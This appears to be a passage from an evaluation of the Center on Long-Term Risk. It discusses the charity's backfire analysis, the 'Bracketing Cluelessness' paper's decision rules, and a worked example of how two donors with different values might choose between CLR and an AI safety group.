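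CLR pays people to look for ways its main projects could do harm, which is unusual for a charity, but outsiders can see little of the result. CLR has published a memo that separates different meanings of "robust", but its 2025 review doesn't name a project that staff stopped or changed because of this research. Supporters have to trust that CLR would notice if its personas or SPI work became dangerous, and most of the analysis that should justify their trust is private. That analysis would be the most useful part of CLR's unpublished work for an independent reader to examine.

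### Can anyone know the long-term effects?

Listing the ways a project could backfire helps only if someone can compare them with the benefits. Some philosophers think this is often impossible for the far future. They call a person clueless about a choice when the evidence doesn't support judging that either option is better or that the two are equally good.

Suppose a project will either prevent a certain amount of suffering or cause the same amount. If it has a 60 per cent chance of helping, its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 of that amount. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected benefit is −0.2. Someone who can't justify any particular figure between 40 and 60 per cent doesn't know whether to expect good or harm. Choosing the midpoint of 50 per cent, which gives an expected benefit of zero, doesn't solve this, because the evidence doesn't support that figure any more than the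 others.

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, proposes a way to make decisions in this situation. It develops the intuition that people should set aside, or bracket, the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. All four have past or present ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which includes the paper on its research list for 2025.

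They describe two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, the decision-maker leaves out every being for whom it is unclear which option is best, and adds up the effects on the others. In top-down bracketing, the decision-maker looks for the largest groups of beings for which one option is clearly best, and chooses that option.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose diverting a river would give one farmer a benefit worth 1. It would also give one of two villages a benefit worth 5 and do the other harm worth 7, but nobody has any idea which village would gain. Someone using bottom-up bracketing considers each village separately and can't say whether the diversion would be good for it, so they ignore both villages and approve the plan for the farmer's sake. Someone using top-down bracketing considers everyone together and rejects the plan, because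 the total is 1 + 5 − 7 = −1 whichever village gains.

This example illustrates Kollin and colleagues' point that the bottom-up version violates statewise dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option that turns out worse in every possible case. The top-down version respects the principle. Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such preferences might agree to a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids this outcome.

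They argue that bracketing favours neartermism, the view that altruists should focus on helping beings in the near future, over longtermism. For example, morphine clearly benefits a dying patient, but no one can predict its effects a million years from now. Once the donor brackets those distant effects, a strong reason to provide the morphine remains. Most of the hoped-for benefits of s-risk research lie in the distant future, so if donors are clueless about those, bracketing removes almost the whole case for the research.

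This directly challenges CLR's mission, and it comes from people who know its work very well. Clifton resigned over similar doubts, but DiGiovanni still leads the research on SPIs. His position may be consistent, because the paper's conclusion about s-risk work applies only where people are clueless, and someone might hope that SPIs are an exception.

Supporters of CLR can also reject the premise if they think careful people can give rough probabilities for the far future and should act on them, as they do when they choose a career or start a company. Or they may accept that nobody knows enough yet and pay for research that could change this. The second reply justifies strategic readiness better than it justifies proposals to AI companies, and it becomes less convincing if years of research don't settle which actions help.

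Cluelessness is also a problem for groups that try to prevent extinction or make AI safe, because their work has unpredictable effects over millions of years too. Even the morphine might do more harm than good in the very long run, which is why the case for it needs something like bracketing. A donor who stops funding CLR because of cluelessness should therefore have the same doubts about other longtermist charities.

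### How two donors could read the same record

Maya and Tom each have £10,000 to give to either the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or a general AI safety group. They agree about everything CLR has published, and both assume that a gift of this size would make some difference. During its appeal for 2023, CLR told a prospective donor that a gift would help even if the appeal missed its target, because CLR might otherwise have to shrink sooner.

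They also agree on the invented estimates in the first two rows of the table, where one unit is a tiny reduction in risk. CLR gets a higher figure for suffering because it studies threats and malice, while the safety group gets a higher one for extinction, its main concern.

| | CLR | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of astronomical suffering | 3 | 1 |
| Reduction in the risk of extinction | 1 | 4 |
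| Maya's total, counting suffering 20 times as much | 61 | 24 |
| Tom's total, counting both equally | 4 | 5 |

Maya holds a suffering-focused view and would give to CLR. Tom prefers the safety group because he thinks extinction would be just as bad as astronomical suffering, since it would prevent so many happy lives. He would choose CLR too if he counted astronomical suffering as more than one and a half times as bad as extinction. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* also says that people can value this work without being particularly suffering-focused, for instance because they want to prevent disasters with many very badly off victims.

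If CLR's work on suffering had a 20 per cent chance of backfiring and doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, its expected reduction in suffering risk would fall from 3 to 1.8, and Maya's total for CLR would fall to 37. She would still choose CLR. If the chance were above about 31 per cent, she would choose the safety group, at least if its own work had no similar danger. If Maya thinks the chance could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent, her total for CLR ranges from 37 to −11, and she can no longer use the estimates to choose between the groups. She might then bracket the far future and pay for pain relief for patients alive today.

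CLR's own leaders have taken both of these paths: Taylor left largely over values, as Tom might, and Clifton over cluelessness, as Maya might.

The two donors should therefore ask CLR for different evidence. Tom needs to know how much its research on language models adds to what other safety groups would have found anyway. Maya needs a better estimate of the chance of backfiring, and the research most likely to give her one is mostly unpublished.
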